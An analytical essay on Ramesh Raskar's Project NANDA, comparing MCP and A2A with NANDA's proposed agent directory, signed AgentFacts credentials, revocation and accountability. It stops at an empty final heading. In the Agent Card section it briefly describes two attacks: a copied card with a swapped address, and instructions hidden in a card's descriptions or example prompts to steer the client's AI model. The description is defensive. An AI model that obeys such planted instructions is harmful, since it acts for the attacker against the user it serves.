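# Ramesh Raskar on MCP, A2A and interoperability protocols for AI agents

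## What MCP and A2A do, and where Raskar places NANDA

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, choosing actions and calling tools with limited human direction. To do much useful work, it has to reach systems outside itself, and it may have to pass work to agents that other people run. Two open standards now cover much of that communication. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) so that agents could exchange messages and tasks. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) dates MCP's launch to November 2024 and A2A's to April 2025.

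Ramesh Raskar, an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab who also works on computational imaging and health technology, considers both protocols useful but incomplete. He founded and directs Project NANDA, an open research effort that began at MIT and designs shared infrastructure for agents with different owners. He usually calls the network he has in mind the "agentic web" or the "Internet of AI Agents".

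NANDA has stood for two different phrases. Luma's April 2025 announcement of a Raskar talk in San Francisco, *MCP, A2A, Nanda .. The Internet of AI Agents*, expands it as "Networked Agents and Decentralized AI". By November 2025 the project was using "Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture", which Raskar and Chari (2026) keep in the subtitle of *Foundations for the Agentic Web*. The newer name fits the work better, because the project is mostly about how agents connect and has little to do with decentralizing the models inside them.

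Project NANDA's *AgenticWeb@NYC Sat Nov 15th 4pm with MIT Prof Ramesh Raskar* sets out a roadmap with three phases. "Foundations of Agentic Web" is the infrastructure that lets agents find one another and communicate across platforms and protocols. "Agentic Commerce" adds prices, payments and markets, including markets in knowledge. "Society of Agents", the most speculative phase, has large populations of agents learning together while their owners keep their data private. MIT Media Lab's *NANDA* page now divides the research into two themes for sponsors, one on foundations and one on behavior, markets and society. The comparison with MCP and A2A is almost entirely about the foundations.

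### One trip through both protocols

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, and the airline runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the assistant's MCP client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts. A fare-search tool might require an origin, a destination and a date. The model picks the tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and those three values, and the server returns the fares as text or structured data.

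The specification also covers calls that go wrong. In its sample error, the server returns a message that the departure date is in the past, so that the model can correct the date and try again. If the server needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it returns an "input required" result and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. There should always be a person who can refuse a tool call.

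Since July 28, 2026, every MCP request has been self-contained. It carries the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. Earlier versions began with a handshake and could maintain a session, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both. If a server needs to keep track of something between requests, such as a half-finished booking, it gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back on the next call.

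With MCP, the assistant does the planning and the airline's server runs functions on request. With A2A, the assistant hands the whole job to the airline's booking agent. That agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the airline's domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`). The card gives the agent's name, provider and skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and the kind of login it requires. The assistant fetches the card, picks the first listed connection type it supports, obtains credentials separately and sends the agent a message.

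The A2A specification uses this case as an example. The client sends "Book me a flight". The booking agent opens a task, gives it an ID, marks it "input required" and asks where the traveler wants to fly from and to. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York" under the same task ID. During the work, the client can check the task's status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the booking agent will post them. A successful task ends in the state "completed" and includes its output, which A2A calls an artifact. In this case, the artifact would be an itinerary. If the booking agent needs further permission, it can pause the task in the state "authorization required".

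The assistant never sees the booking agent's tools, memory or model. In the two-part builder's guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) treats this opacity as the whole difference between A2A and MCP, and adds that the remote agent will usually call MCP servers to do its work. A single booking can therefore use both protocols, with A2A between the two agents and MCP between the booking agent and the fare database. The A2A documentation recommends this division of labor.

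### What the exchange takes for granted

To fetch the airline's A2A card, the assistant first needed the airline's domain. A2A's guidance on discovery lists three routes: the client already knows the domain or works it out, it queries a curated registry, or a developer has entered the details in its configuration. The guidance prescribes no standard way to query a registry. MCP's `tools/list` starts one step later, since it lists the tools on a server that the client can already reach. These gaps matter little for a large airline, whose domain is well known. But if the traveler also wants a walking tour from a two-person company in Lisbon, somebody must have put that company's agent in a catalog, and the assistant must know which catalog to query and how. Ghumare, writing on the website of the foundation that now hosts A2A, concludes that anyone running agents in large numbers will end up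 "building or buying an index".

An A2A client should check the server's TLS certificate, as a browser does, to confirm that it has reached the intended domain. Since version 1.0, a card may also carry a signature, with an exact procedure for checking it, that a client can use to detect tampering. A fraudulent tour company with a properly registered domain can pass both checks. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. MCP doesn't establish whether a server is trustworthy either. Clients must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server, and they cannot rely on names to tell servers apart, because two servers may use the same one.

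Finally, the itinerary may come back with the wrong date, or the tour may not exist. The task will still be marked "completed", because the agent that did the work also sets its state. The task's ID, message history and artifacts are decent evidence of what passed between the two agents, but they don't establish who pays the traveler back or whether the next customer's assistant will be told about the problem. A2A doesn't handle the payment either. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate payment protocol that runs alongside it.

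Raskar gives his own list of what is missing in a 2026 talk with Maria Gorskikh, a core contributor to the project, transcribed in AI Engineer's *The Agentic Web* (2026). He says that agents from different vendors lack a common means of finding one another, that an agent can't carry its identity or the trust placed in it from one platform to the next, and that organizations have no open system through which their agents can do business and work together. Finding the tour company and trusting its card fall under the first two items. The failed tour fits the third only loosely, because being able to pay a stranger's agent doesn't mean being able to get the money back. The MIT Media Lab page mentions "accountability gaps" in a list of systemic risks for the second research theme to study. Raskar's public statements offer less on the failed tour than on the trip's other two problems.

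### An addition to the two protocols

Raskar does not propose to replace either protocol. The Luma announcement credits MCP and A2A with "significant progress" in communication between agents and assigns the remaining "larger architectural challenges" to NANDA. The Project NANDA event page, seven months later, divides the work the same way. It says MCP and A2A have brought momentum to "syntax and protocols", while NANDA addresses discovery, checking capabilities and coordinating very large numbers of agents. Event organizers may have drafted both texts, so the wording may not be Raskar's. In the 2026 talk he names neither protocol but still describes a missing layer.

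In the trip, NANDA would mostly be used before the first A2A request. The assistant would look up the tour company's agent in the NANDA Index, the project's proposed top-level directory, and inspect its AgentFacts, a signed description of the agent. It could then send the task over A2A as before. The project's simulator, NandaTown, likewise separates the registry from communication. They are two of the twelve replaceable parts it splits the agentic web into, so a developer can swap one without changing the other.

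The projects overlap more than this suggests. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes A2A as a standard for how agents "discover each other", which is also NANDA's first promise. Much of the overlap is only in the wording, because discovery in A2A mostly means reading an agent's card once you know where to look, while Raskar means finding out where to look. But the A2A community is also exploring standard ways to query registries. If it agrees on one, A2A will do some of what NANDA aims to do, and the two will complement each other less than they do now.

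### The Web of Agents proposal

*Position* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest argument for common standards that Raskar has co-written. Sharma, de Vos and Anne-Marie Kermarrec of EPFL in Lausanne wrote it with Raskar and Pradyumna Chari of MIT. They worry about fragmentation, and imagine a major airline whose booking agent offers live seat selection over one protocol. A customer whose assistant uses a different protocol can't call that agent.

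The paper rejects two obvious remedies. The first is to make everybody adopt a single comprehensive protocol. The paper cites OSI, an elaborate networking standard that lost out to the more pragmatic TCP/IP, on which the internet runs. The second is to write translators between protocols. Translators become outdated when either protocol changes, and they give attackers another target. Translating directly between every pair of *n* protocols also takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators, or 28 for the eight systems in the paper's survey.

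The authors want a small set of shared conventions instead, and they take nearly all of them from the existing web. They call the result the Web of Agents. It has four components:

- Messaging. Agents send each other ordinary HTTP requests, as browsers do.
- Interaction documents. Each agent publishes an account of what it needs and what it returns, in any format, including plain English. A language model can read it and can ask the other agent when something is unclear.
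- State. A session identifier, like a website's cookie, holds a conversation together, and databases hold whatever an agent must remember for longer.
- Discovery. Each agent has a web address and describes its abilities at a standard path on its site, and search engines crawl those descriptions.

To show that this is practical, the team modified the code of A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and a third protocol called Agora. Each modification took about 200 lines, and agents on different protocols could then find and talk to one another. In a test with one A2A agent and one IBM-protocol agent, the overhead per request rose from 9.17 to 10.4 milliseconds for A2A and from 93.04 to 96.02 milliseconds for IBM's protocol. The language model took 3.3 seconds on average, so the added delay would be unnoticeable. This is good evidence that connecting the protocols takes little code and adds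 little delay, but it has little bearing on whether rival companies will adopt the conventions or how the scheme would fare with dishonest agents.

Part of the paper is also out of date. IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A has moved to the foundation that already housed MCP. The paper objects to A2A's use of JSON-RPC, a more specialized request format, but A2A 1.0 also accepts plain HTTP requests. The paper marks A2A as having no state management, which seems inconsistent with the current protocol's stateful tasks. On sessions, MCP has moved in the opposite direction from the Web of Agents, which would keep session state hidden in the transport. MCP's maintainers report that an identifier the model can see "works better than session state hidden in the transport".

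The paper holds up best on discovery. Only two of the eight systems earned a full mark for it; A2A's discovery was "static" and MCP had none. But the paper's remedy relies on web addresses and on DNS, the service that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. In the 2026 talk, Raskar lists DNS among the systems that agents will strain.

### Whether anyone needs another layer

Sharma and colleagues respond to the objection that standards are premature and that the market will settle on its own in time. They point to messaging apps, where the market did produce winners, but most of those winners cannot exchange messages with one another. They also concede that early standards can slow a field down, and say this is why they keep the set so small.

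A simpler objection is that most people who deploy agents have no use for NANDA. In Markets & Machines' *Project NANDA*, the newsletter writer Kannan, who had just met Raskar, describes an agent that answers questions about options on India's National Stock Exchange through an MCP server, and a second MCP connection that executes trades on its signals. This works without NANDA because both ends belong to one setup, so there are no outside agents to discover or vet, and another layer would be "overhead you can skip". Kannan sees a need for NANDA once the trading agent has to get a volatility index from another firm's agent, or sell its own signals to bots it has never dealt with. Even then, a directory with few agents is of little use, so nobody has much reason to join first.

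This seems right, though if anything it overstates the need for NANDA. Many agents already work across company boundaries without it. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and other companies' apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect. Those companies know each other and arranged the connection beforehand. A corporate travel assistant that books only with a dozen contracted airlines and hotel chains doesn't need NANDA either, since a developer can list the twelve agent card addresses in a file.

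The traveler who wants a walking tour in Lisbon this afternoon is in a different situation. No one has connected the traveler's assistant with a seller, so it has to find one and judge it on the spot. Raskar expects trillions of agents, routinely dealing across organizations. The value of a shared discovery and trust layer depends on how far that forecast comes true. The layer also wouldn't have to be open. A marketplace could find and vet sellers for the Lisbon tour, but it would then decide which tour companies get in.

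## Finding agents: the NANDA Index and the case against relying on DNS

In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) doubt that DNS could handle adding agents to its listings. DNS is already a directory that anyone on the internet can join, and an A2A client uses it whenever it fetches an Agent Card, so adding agents to it would be the obvious way to make the Lisbon tour company's agent findable.

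They argue that the internet may soon serve trillions of always-on agents instead of five billion people with browsers. These agents will move between hosts every few seconds, create and discard helpers, and need to find and check unfamiliar agents within milliseconds. DNS suits names whose addresses seldom change. Internet providers' resolvers keep copies of DNS records to save work. Each record has a time to live (TTL), which limits how long a resolver may reuse its copy, but some providers ignore short TTLs. In the worst case, according to the paper, a change takes 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone.

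The figure of trillions of agents is a projection. The paper notes that cloud providers already process trillions of serverless function calls a month, but a function call doesn't need a public name, and neither will most of the helpers an agent creates for itself. According to the paper, there are about 1.1 billion websites, of which only 193 million are active.

The delay of 24 to 48 hours applies to the slowest resolvers. Large providers can pick up a change in seconds, and whoever runs an agent can usually choose which resolver it uses. The delay also mostly affects changes to existing records. If the tour company lists an agent under a new name, resolvers have no old copy to return.

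The paper also considers giving every agent its own network address. IPv4, the older addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and leasing a trillion at about $0.40 a month each would cost $400 billion a month. IPv6 has plenty of addresses, but cloud and mobile systems change them often, and routers would have to store a route for every agent. (A billion such routes would make a table of about a million entries a thousand times larger, not a million times as the paper says.) The case against separate addresses is convincing, but agents don't need them, because they can share one address as many websites do, at locations such as `example.com/agent1`. The paper's main objection to sharing is the control it gives the host.

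### Upgrading DNS or replacing it

*Upgrade or Switch* compares two options. The upgrade would add agent information to DNS records and use DNS Push, an extension that sends changes to subscribed resolvers. The switch would give agents new identifiers and build a separate network to look them up.

| | Upgrade | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 12–18 months | 3–5 years |
| Speed of changes | Under a second worldwide (target) | Milliseconds (target) |
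| Existing browsers and firewalls | Keep working unchanged | Need gateways or new support |
| Finding agents by ability | Limited | Richer, through a new protocol |

The paper doesn't explain the basis for either timeline, and the shorter one is hard to believe. It includes a worldwide rollout of IPv6, which by the paper's figures carries only about 44% of traffic after years of slow adoption. That timeline, eighteen months from mid-2025, also ends in December 2026, and the main proposals for putting agents in DNS are still drafts. The longer estimate, for the switch, may be just as optimistic, since it depends on many organizations adopting something new.

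If the upgrade could meet its target, the speed advantage of switching would be the difference between a second and a few milliseconds. The paper allows an agent 0.25 to 3 seconds to complete an outside task, most of it presumably spent waiting for the language model. It also acknowledges that nobody has measured whether agents need to find each other in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds, and until someone does, the speed argument for replacing DNS is weak.

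The paper predicts "some combination of both" rather than choosing a side, though it says that new index architectures "may ultimately be necessary". Its main analogy, the move from dial-up to broadband, also fits a combination better than a complete replacement, because DSL ran over the same copper phone lines as dial-up.

### One lookup, step by step

Later in 2025, Raskar, Chari and colleagues argued more strongly against relying on DNS. In *Beyond DNS* (2025), they wrote that an open agentic internet "cannot be realized within the constraints of DNS" and proposed the NANDA Index, which holds only information that rarely changes and points to everything else.

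Suppose the tour company has registered its agent as `@lisbonwalks`. A lookup would go like this:

1. The traveler's assistant sends the name to the Index.
2. The Index returns an AgentAddr, a short signed record. It contains the agent's ID and name, one or two web addresses for its AgentFacts, sometimes the address of a routing service, and a TTL. In the paper's sample record, the TTL is one hour.
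3. The assistant fetches the agent's signed AgentFacts. It can get them from the company's own site, or from a third party if it doesn't want the company to know who is asking.
4. The assistant reads a live address from the AgentFacts, connects to it and sends the task, for instance over A2A.

For an agent in a company's registry, the Index may return only a pointer to that registry, where the assistant continues the lookup. If the AgentAddr lists a routing service, which the paper calls an adaptive resolver, the assistant can skip the AgentFacts and ask the service for an address. The service picks a server based on load or location and returns a temporary address. The paper also describes going straight from the AgentAddr to the agent, although the record as specified has no field for the agent's own address. The authors list this among their open questions.

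The assistant still uses DNS in this design, because the web addresses in the sample record are on ordinary domains such as `salesforce.com`. The Index adds a way around stale DNS records cached by resolvers. An agent that moves can publish a new web address in its AgentFacts, so nobody has to wait for resolvers to update the records for the old one.

Even so, this doesn't help an agent that moves every few seconds. Clients may reuse an agent's stable addresses for one to six hours and its rotating addresses for 5 to 15 minutes. Only the routing service can keep up, either by giving answers that last 30 to 60 seconds or by forwarding each request itself. The service has to stay in one place so that clients can find it. Busy websites already work this way, with a fixed address in front of a changing set of servers. The paper suggests building the routing service with Envoy or NGINX, two common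 tools that work just as well behind a DNS name.

The lookup also starts with a name, which the traveler doesn't have, so something else would have to turn "walking tour in Lisbon" into `@lisbonwalks`. *Beyond DNS* says that the small records limit searching, and it leaves open whether outside search engines may crawl the Index.

### A quilt of registries

Raskar and his co-authors don't expect every agent to register with NANDA. They describe the Index as a "quilt" that joins registries with different owners, and the form of a name shows who is responsible for the agent:

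- `@agentx` is for individuals and independent businesses that register directly.
- `@japan:shop` is for agents in a section tied to a country, much like a country's web domain.
- `@company` leads to a company's agent store, where the client must continue the search. `@company:shop` leads directly to one agent that the company has made visible but still manages.
- `@DID:company` and `@DID:company:agent` do the same for Web3 marketplaces. A DID, or decentralized identifier, is an identifier that doesn't depend on a central registry.

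MCP and A2A would work with the NANDA Index without changing. The Index could point to a registry of MCP servers, a registry of A2A agents or a single A2A agent. An A2A server could put its existing Agent Card inside its AgentFacts and run as before.

Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that the Index will hold less information about agents whose owners keep tight control of them. For a company that lists only `@company`, it holds little more than the store's location.

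### Checking the numbers

The abstract of *Beyond DNS* lists "five concrete guarantees", including rapid global lookup for new agents. These are design targets, and the paper reports no benchmark for any of them. Its progress table rates sub-second reachability as only partly specified.

The target for record size is 120 bytes, but the paper's own sample AgentAddr is much larger. Its ID, name and three web addresses come to 232 characters, and the Ed25519 signature the paper specifies adds 64 bytes, so the record is about 300 bytes with its TTL. Without the two optional web addresses, it still has 130 characters before the signature. A compact encoding would help, but 16 bytes for the ID, 4 for the TTL and 64 for the signature would leave only 36 for a name and a web address. The 120-byte figure is therefore better read as an aspiration. The larger size doesn't rule out the design, since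 a trillion 300-byte records would take up a manageable 300 terabytes.

The figures for updates explain the design better. Raskar and colleagues want each shard, or slice of the Index, to handle 10,000 updates a second, and they say ten billion updates an hour would create a bottleneck. That is about 2.8 million a second, which would take 278 shards. A large company could run that many. But if a trillion agents each changed address every 15 minutes, the Index would need about 111,000. This is why Raskar and colleagues keep frequent changes out of it. They say this cuts updates to the Index ten-thousandfold, which would bring ten billion an hour down to a million, well within the capacity of one shard. They don't show how they got that factor, and the servers that host AgentFacts still have to handle the updates.

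NandaTown, the project's simulator, can't provide the missing measurements without modification. It runs many agents through a scenario that a developer describes in a short file. Raskar and Gorskikh list five experiments: a marketplace, an auction, a vote, a consensus problem and a supply chain. The agents can follow simple scripts or use real AI models. Scripted runs are repeatable, so a developer who swaps in another registry can check whether the auction still ends properly or whether the agents recover after a failure.

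By default, though, messages in NandaTown arrive instantly, and the registry is a table in the program's own memory. A simulated lookup doesn't cross a network or wait for a busy server, and it may never touch the live NANDA Index, so its speed doesn't show how fast the real Index is. Testing that would require realistic delays and traffic or, better, timed lookups on the live service.

### The competition in late 2026

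NANDA is one of many attempts to build a directory for agents. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them in July 2026, but omits NANDA and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Its authors work at Ericsson, and Jimenez designed one of the 15. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) covers both NANDA and Entra, but its co-authors include Raskar and several people from Cisco, which created much of the rival AGNTCY directory. Its account of Entra dates from October 2025, when Microsoft had published few technical details.

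| Directory | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Central catalog of public MCP servers; publishers must prove they own the names they use | Lists only MCP servers |
| A2A's well-known address | Serves an Agent Card at a fixed path on the agent's domain; a host with several agents can publish a list | The client must already know the domain |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory | Searches by skill across a network of servers | Needs descriptions in its own format |
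| Microsoft Entra Agent ID (as of October 2025) | Lets a company manage agents built with Microsoft's tools | Made for a company's own agents |
| DNS-AID | Publishes agent records in DNS under the owner's domain | No search by skill; still a draft |
| NANDA Index (2025 design) | Turns a known name into a pointer to the agent's description | No search by skill |

Of these, only AGNTCY comes close to what the traveler in Lisbon needs. Jimenez and colleagues call it the most complete federated directory they surveyed, and Cisco runs a working copy. Its skill categories include natural language processing and computer vision, which describe an agent's technology better than the service it sells. AGNTCY also labels agents by field, which might help, but the tour company would have to register first.

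No mechanism in the Ericsson survey covers every situation, from a fixed set of tools to a search of the open internet. Singh and colleagues planned to combine two of them. The NANDA Index would be a neutral switchboard between organizations, and AGNTCY would later add search by ability. This division is sensible because each would provide what the other lacks.

Larger companies are working on both halves as well. *Federated Discovery and Search for Agentic Resources* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, proposes a common way to catalog and search for agents and tools. Verisign, which runs the .com domain, is pursuing the upgrade that *Upgrade or Switch* considered. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) would add two new types of DNS record for agents. A2A's well-known address is also more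 useful because so many organizations support the protocol, more than 150 according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). A client that knows an agent's domain can use that address and has little reason to go through NANDA.

### From replacing DNS to filling its gaps

Raskar now largely accepts this. In July 2026 he, Samuel Sharaf and Pradyumna Chari submitted a proposal for the Index to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing and expires after six months.

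The July 19 version, *Federated Resolution for AI Agent Discovery Using AI Catalog and NandaIndex* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), was still ambitious. It presented NandaIndex as a "global switchboard" that would take a name and tell a client where to look next, whether in DNS-AID, a search service, a company gateway or another registry. An MIT Media Lab preprint, *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web*, makes the same case. It describes the missing piece as "not another discovery protocol but a resolution layer" that picks the right protocol.

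One day later, the revised draft, *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), removed the switchboard by forbidding a registry from sending clients to another directory. It says that discovery through DNS "works well for enterprises with operational DNS infrastructure" and should remain direct. NandaIndex is for small businesses, individuals and projects that have no domain or can't publish agent records on the one they have. The draft doesn't mention trillions of agents, lookups in milliseconds, the AgentAddr or the 120-byte target, and its sample record is about 600 characters long.

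This claim is much smaller than the one in *Beyond DNS*, and better, because it describes people who exist now. The change in position may not be complete, since the draft still cites the switchboard as broader experimental work.

The draft's two main examples are not equally strong. Moon Bakery, a fictional small business, owns a domain but has no agent catalog on it, and another company hosts its Agent Card. The registry checks that the bakery controls the domain and then links `orders@moon-bakery.example` to the card. In the sample record, the bakery proves its control with a file in the `/.well-known/` folder of its website. If it can put a file there, it can probably publish a small catalog there too, and then it doesn't need the registry. The draft also allows other proof, such as a statement from the company that sold the domain, which would suit a bakery that can't edit its site.

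John, the other example, has an email address at `example.net` but doesn't control that domain, so he can't publish anything on it. His agent may run on a computer at home. A registry that verifies his mailbox and links it to a hosted Agent Card gives others a way to find his agent, which DNS-AID and A2A's well-known address don't.

Raskar and Gorskikh divide the sign-up routes the same way in their talk. Enterprises run their own catalogs and register a gateway. Owners of existing websites will later be able to use DNS-AID. Everyone else can get a web address for their agent, without owning a domain, by filling in a form at Host39, a sign-up and hosting service. Messages go first to a "message box" that checks the sender, filters spam and holds requests until the agent is ready, which would suit John if he turns his computer off at night.

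The tour company could use Host39 too, but the traveler's assistant might still not find the company. Raskar and colleagues allow many independent registries and leave each client to choose one in its settings. The registries don't forward queries or exchange records. If the company has registered with one and the assistant searches another, the assistant gets an empty list.

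## Trust and accountability: signed AgentFacts compared with A2A Agent Cards

Suppose the traveler's assistant finds the Lisbon tour company's agent. Before it pays a deposit, it needs reason to believe that a real company runs the agent and that the tour exists. The website's TLS certificate only proves control of a domain. Raskar and colleagues object in *Beyond DNS* that it shows nothing about an agent's code or behavior. The A2A Agent Card doesn't help much either, since the company wrote it about itself.

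AgentFacts lets other organizations vouch for individual claims about an agent, whereas an A2A Agent Card is the provider's own description of it. The issuer signs each vouched-for claim as a verifiable credential, so anyone can check who made it and whether it has been changed since.

### The translation agent's record

The sample record in *Beyond DNS* describes a translation agent that belongs to Salesforce. Much of it could come from an Agent Card: the name, version, address and login methods, and two skills, translation and summarization. The record's additions include a jurisdiction (the United States), a performance score of 4.8, availability of 99.93% over 90 days, the date of the last audit, a link to the auditor's evidence, and a certification that runs from March 15, 2025 to March 15, 2026.

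A client that wanted to use the agent would make four checks:

1. It verifies the Index operator's signature on the AgentAddr, the short record that points to the AgentFacts. This shows that nobody has swapped the addresses.
2. It fetches the AgentFacts and verifies each issuer's signature.
3. It compares those issuers with the ones it has chosen to accept. It can set a stricter rule, such as two independent audits.
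4. It checks that no credential has expired and that no issuer has withdrawn one.

The sample lacks the signatures and the address for a list of withdrawn credentials that these checks need. Salesforce could sign the whole record once, but then the client couldn't tell which claims came from Salesforce and which from the auditor. Salesforce also issued the certification, so it is vouching for its own agent. The auditor is identified only as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which sounds more like a program than a firm.

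The record has nothing about the agent's code either, although that was half of the complaint about TLS. Raskar and colleagues promise a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's list of software components, but this would only identify the list, not prove that Salesforce's servers run what is on it.

An outside auditor could still test the record's claims. According to the record, the agent translates between more than 25 languages, but the list that follows has only six. A signature would protect both statements from tampering without showing which is right. An auditor could find out by sending test sentences, and could also time the replies against the agent's limit of 300 milliseconds. The evidence link points to IPFS, a storage network where a file's address depends on its contents, so nobody could later replace the report unnoticed. But the audit would only cover the agent as it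 was that day, and Salesforce could change the model afterward.

A law firm with a confidential merger could fetch the AgentFacts of ten translation agents from a third-party host, and of the ten, only the agent it hires would learn of its interest. Raskar and colleagues estimate that this private lookup adds 30 to 60 milliseconds, and they rate it as only partly specified. The host can see who is asking unless the firm uses an anonymizing network such as Tor. The Index operator may also see which names the firm looked up.

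### The Agent Card comparison in late 2026

Raskar and colleagues compared AgentFacts with the Agent Card on seven points in 2025. A2A has changed a good deal since then.

| Point | The card in 2025, according to Raskar and colleagues | A2A now | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advertises an address and skills for JSON-RPC requests | Supports two more request formats; no standard field for audits or code | Mostly |
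| Discovery | One fetch from a fixed path on the agent's domain | Same, with a new file name; catalogs are an option, but clients have no standard way to query them | Yes |
| Freshness | No TTL | Servers should set a cache lifetime for the card | Mostly not |
| Trust | HTTPS, an optional token and self-declared claims | Adds optional signatures; claims are still self-declared | Partly |
| Privacy | Every lookup reaches the agent's host | Same, unless the client gets the card from a catalog | Mostly |
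| Size | 0.3–1 KB, against 1–3 KB for AgentFacts | The specification's sample card is over 2 KB | No |
| Best use | Stable agents in a single marketplace | Also connects agents on different companies' platforms | No |

The biggest change is card signatures, which A2A 1.0 standardized. *Card signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, explains that TLS protects only the connection, whereas a signed card can still be verified after a registry has stored it and passed it on. But A2A doesn't require signatures, and developers using AG2 have to turn on both signing and checking themselves.

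Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A signature exposes this if the client knows whose key to expect. In the other, the attacker hides instructions to the client's AI model in the card's description or example prompts. A signature doesn't prevent this, because attackers can sign their own cards. AgentFacts contains descriptions too, so it has the same weakness.

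Clients can therefore verify who signed a card, but the claims in it are still the provider's own. The best remaining argument for AgentFacts is that A2A has no standard way for an auditor to vouch for one skill and later withdraw that approval.

Discovery also raises a privacy problem for the agent's owner. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, objects that Agent Cards expose all of an agent's capabilities during discovery, and that showing everyone the same card makes the agent easy to track. The first objection is too strong, because an A2A agent can keep some details for an extended card that only logged-in clients receive. A public AgentFacts record would make an agent just as easy to track. Raskar and colleagues suggest that agents could prove a qualification without revealing the full credential, but they leave this to future work.

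MCP's rules deal mostly with permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If the airline's MCP server uses it, the server rejects any request without an access token and tells the client where to get one. The traveler approves the access, an authorization server issues a token, and the client attaches the token to every request. Each token is for one MCP server, and other servers must refuse it. The July 2026 revision made it harder to mix up authorization servers, though Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes the changes as clarifications of established practice. These rules protect the traveler's account and the airline's server, but they don't help the client check whether the advertised fares are real.

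AgentFacts doesn't answer a question that Trent (2026) raises in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* about a booking that uses both protocols: when the booking agent's request reaches the fare database, "whose token is it?" If the token is the booking agent's own, the database may have no way to tell which traveler approved the purchase.

### Withdrawing a credential in under a second

*Beyond DNS* lists sub-second revocation among its guarantees. An issuer revokes a credential by withdrawing it before it expires, for instance because someone has hijacked the agent. Raskar and colleagues write that credentials lasting less than five minutes allow sub-second revocation, but short lifetimes alone don't. Suppose an issuer signs a credential at 12:00 that is valid until 12:05, and withdraws it one second later. A client that checks only the signature and the expiry time, which it can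 do offline, will accept the credential for another four minutes and 59 seconds. If withdrawals come at random moments, the average delay is two and a half minutes.

Other parts of the sample last longer, including the certification, which lasts a year. The AgentAddr has a TTL of an hour, so a client may keep using an old pointer for up to an hour after the Index operator corrects it.

Short credential lifetimes also create a lot of work for issuers. If a trillion agents each renewed one credential every five minutes, issuers would have to sign about 3.3 billion a second. An outside auditor can't retest an agent that often, so it would mostly be re-signing old results.

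To reject a withdrawn credential within a second, the client has to check its status at the moment of use. Raskar and colleagues provide for this with status lists that issuers publish. Each check requires a network request, which may reveal to the issuer which agent the client is about to deal with. A list that covers many credentials reduces this risk, because the issuer can't see which entry the client wanted. If the list is unavailable, the client must either turn the agent away or accept a credential that may have been withdrawn.

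In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues mention a compromise that web certificates already support. The agent's server regularly collects proof that its certificate is still good and sends it to each client. The client then doesn't need to contact the issuer, but if each proof lasts one minute, the client may trust an agent for up to a minute after its certificate is revoked.

A five-minute delay hardly matters for a walking tour, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that moves money. Raskar and colleagues list the revocation protocols as future work.

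### Logs, responsibility and disputes

If the guide never turns up, withdrawing the company's credential protects later customers but doesn't get this one a refund. Getting a refund takes a reliable record of what the agents agreed, someone accountable for the company's agent, and a way to settle the dispute.

Raskar and colleagues argue in *Beyond DNS* that without a transparent, append-only log, nobody can assign blame when agents misbehave across borders. Such logs commonly include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The operator can still leave something out, or rebuild the whole chain if nobody else has a copy. *Beyond DNS* doesn't specify the log's format, who keeps it or who may read it. The closest thing in the translation agent's record is its telemetry, a 10% sample kept for seven days.

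The IETF Internet-Draft *A2A Trust* (September 2026) defines an audit log entry for A2A and a way to record permissions that one organization grants another.

AgentFacts does more to identify the responsible party. It lists the provider and the jurisdiction, so a customer would know whom to complain to and which country's rules apply. Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025) add in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* that providers are accountable for what their agents do, a sensible principle that a technical paper can't make law. The sample record also has no field for an insurer, a limit on liability or a complaints address.

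*Beyond DNS* also leaves dispute resolution to future work. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025), which Raskar co-wrote, proposes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. A contract would read the logs of the request, the agreement and the output, and order a refund or a penalty. This could work when an agent fails to deliver a file. For the tour, the logs would show a payment and a confirmation, but not whether the guide was there.

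### Trust scores and company controls

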